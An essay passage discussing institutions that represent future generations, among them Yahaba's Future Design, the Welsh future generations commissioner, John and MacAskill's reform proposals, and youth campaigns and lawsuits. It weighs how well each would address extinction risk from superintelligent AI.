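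Yahaba, a town in northern Japan, has used a method called Future Design to make real decisions. In 2015 it asked one group of residents to represent the present and another to represent a future generation in planning for the years up to 2060, according to Japan Economic Foundation's *Future Design*. *Toward a responsible exit from the research field* (Takahashi, Nakagawa and Saijo, 2024) reports that the town used the method again in 2017 for its public buildings and in 2019 for its general plan. Takahashi is a town official and Saijo invented the method, so they are not neutral sources, but the town would presumably have stopped after the first attempt if it had found the method useless.

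Plain information may explain part of the effect. According to an article from Japan for Sustainability, Yahaba residents had wanted cheaper and tastier tap water, but came to accept that rates had to rise after study sessions with officials about the state of the supply.

The method has a weakness when the danger is extinction. People in Yahaba can imagine looking back from 2060 at whether the town replaced its pipes in time, but anyone who imagines looking back at AI from 2060 has already assumed that humanity survived. To that person, a reckless launch that happened to go well would look like a good decision, and they might well be grateful for it.

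### Institutions for future generations

Some governments have tried giving future people permanent representatives. Hungary had a separate ombudsman for future generations from 2008 to 2012, when the government merged the post into a general ombudsman's office. Israel's parliament had a commissioner from 2001 to 2006. John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, conclude from these cases that bodies with a veto or similar powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government.

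Wales chose a weaker body, which has lasted longer. A 2015 act requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions. A commissioner can review what they do and make recommendations but can't block anything. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a motorway that the commissioner had opposed. The first minister gave both cost and environmental damage as reasons, so it is hard to tell how much difference the commissioner made.

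For now, John and MacAskill recommend modest reforms. One is a research office like the US Office of Technology Assessment, which produced 750 studies for Congress between 1972 and 1995. According to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Congress closed it anyway, so even a body with little power can be abolished.

They also propose a permanent assembly of 50 to 250 citizens whose only job would be to advise on behalf of future generations. A lottery would choose the members, who would serve for about two years on a salary like a legislator's and would not have to win elections or please donors. Ireland's temporary citizens' assembly led to the referendum that ended the country's constitutional ban on abortion, so a government can find such advice hard to ignore.

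Their third proposal would require legislators to publish a statement of how each important bill would affect posterity, without discounting harms merely because they are distant. This would suit a dam or a pension law better than AI, because there may be no AI bill to assess. The companies building superintelligence don't need a new law to continue.

In the longer run, John and MacAskill imagine an upper house of parliament that represents only future generations. Its members would again be chosen by lottery, some from among experts, and both houses would have to approve a bill before it became law. The members' pensions would depend on how well their decisions had turned out decades later.

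Such a house could block a dangerous law, but it couldn't stop a private company from doing something dangerous but legal unless the lower house agreed to new rules. It could also block a safety law that it thought would delay a wonderful future. The pensions have the same weakness as Future Design. Members who allowed a launch with a 20% risk of extinction would be rewarded if it went well, and nobody would be left to reduce their pensions if it went badly.

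The members would also be people alive today, guessing what later people would want, and nobody born in 2150 could vote them out for guessing wrong. If they used their veto to demand the kind of sacrifices that strong longtermism can justify, living voters would probably abolish the body, as Shulman and Thornley's argument about democratic acceptability suggests.

Van Parijs has a smaller role in mind for a guardian of future generations. People of different ages may agree that they should leave the world no worse than they found it, but disagree about whether a pension system or a nuclear reactor meets that standard. A guardian with good experts could expose beliefs that people hold only because they are convenient. This would help less with AI, because experts disagree about the size of the risk. But a guardian could at least make a government explain which estimate it was relying on.

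Future generations have no international representative with any power. In September 2024, UN members adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is not legally binding. They are due to review progress in the session that begins in 2028. In August 2025, the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, which it had agreed to in the same package as the declaration. The panel assesses evidence about AI for governments but has no mandate to speak for people who haven't been born.

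### Campaigns and courts

Young people have already influenced AI law without extra votes. Sneha Revanur founded the campaign group Encode in 2020, when she was 15. Encode co-sponsored a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI that the governor vetoed in 2024, and a milder one that he signed in September 2025. The new law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing such risks and to report serious safety incidents, but it doesn't require them to get approval before releasing a model.

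Courts can also protect people who are too young to vote. In *Held v. Montana*, 16 young people challenged a state law that stopped officials from considering greenhouse gases when reviewing energy projects. They won in 2023, and Montana's supreme court upheld the decision in December 2024. Their case relied on the state constitution, which guarantees a clean and healthful environment "for present and future generations". A similar case about superintelligence would be harder to win, because hardly any constitution has a comparable guarantee about technology, and the plaintiffs would have to prove a danger that hasn't yet harmed them.
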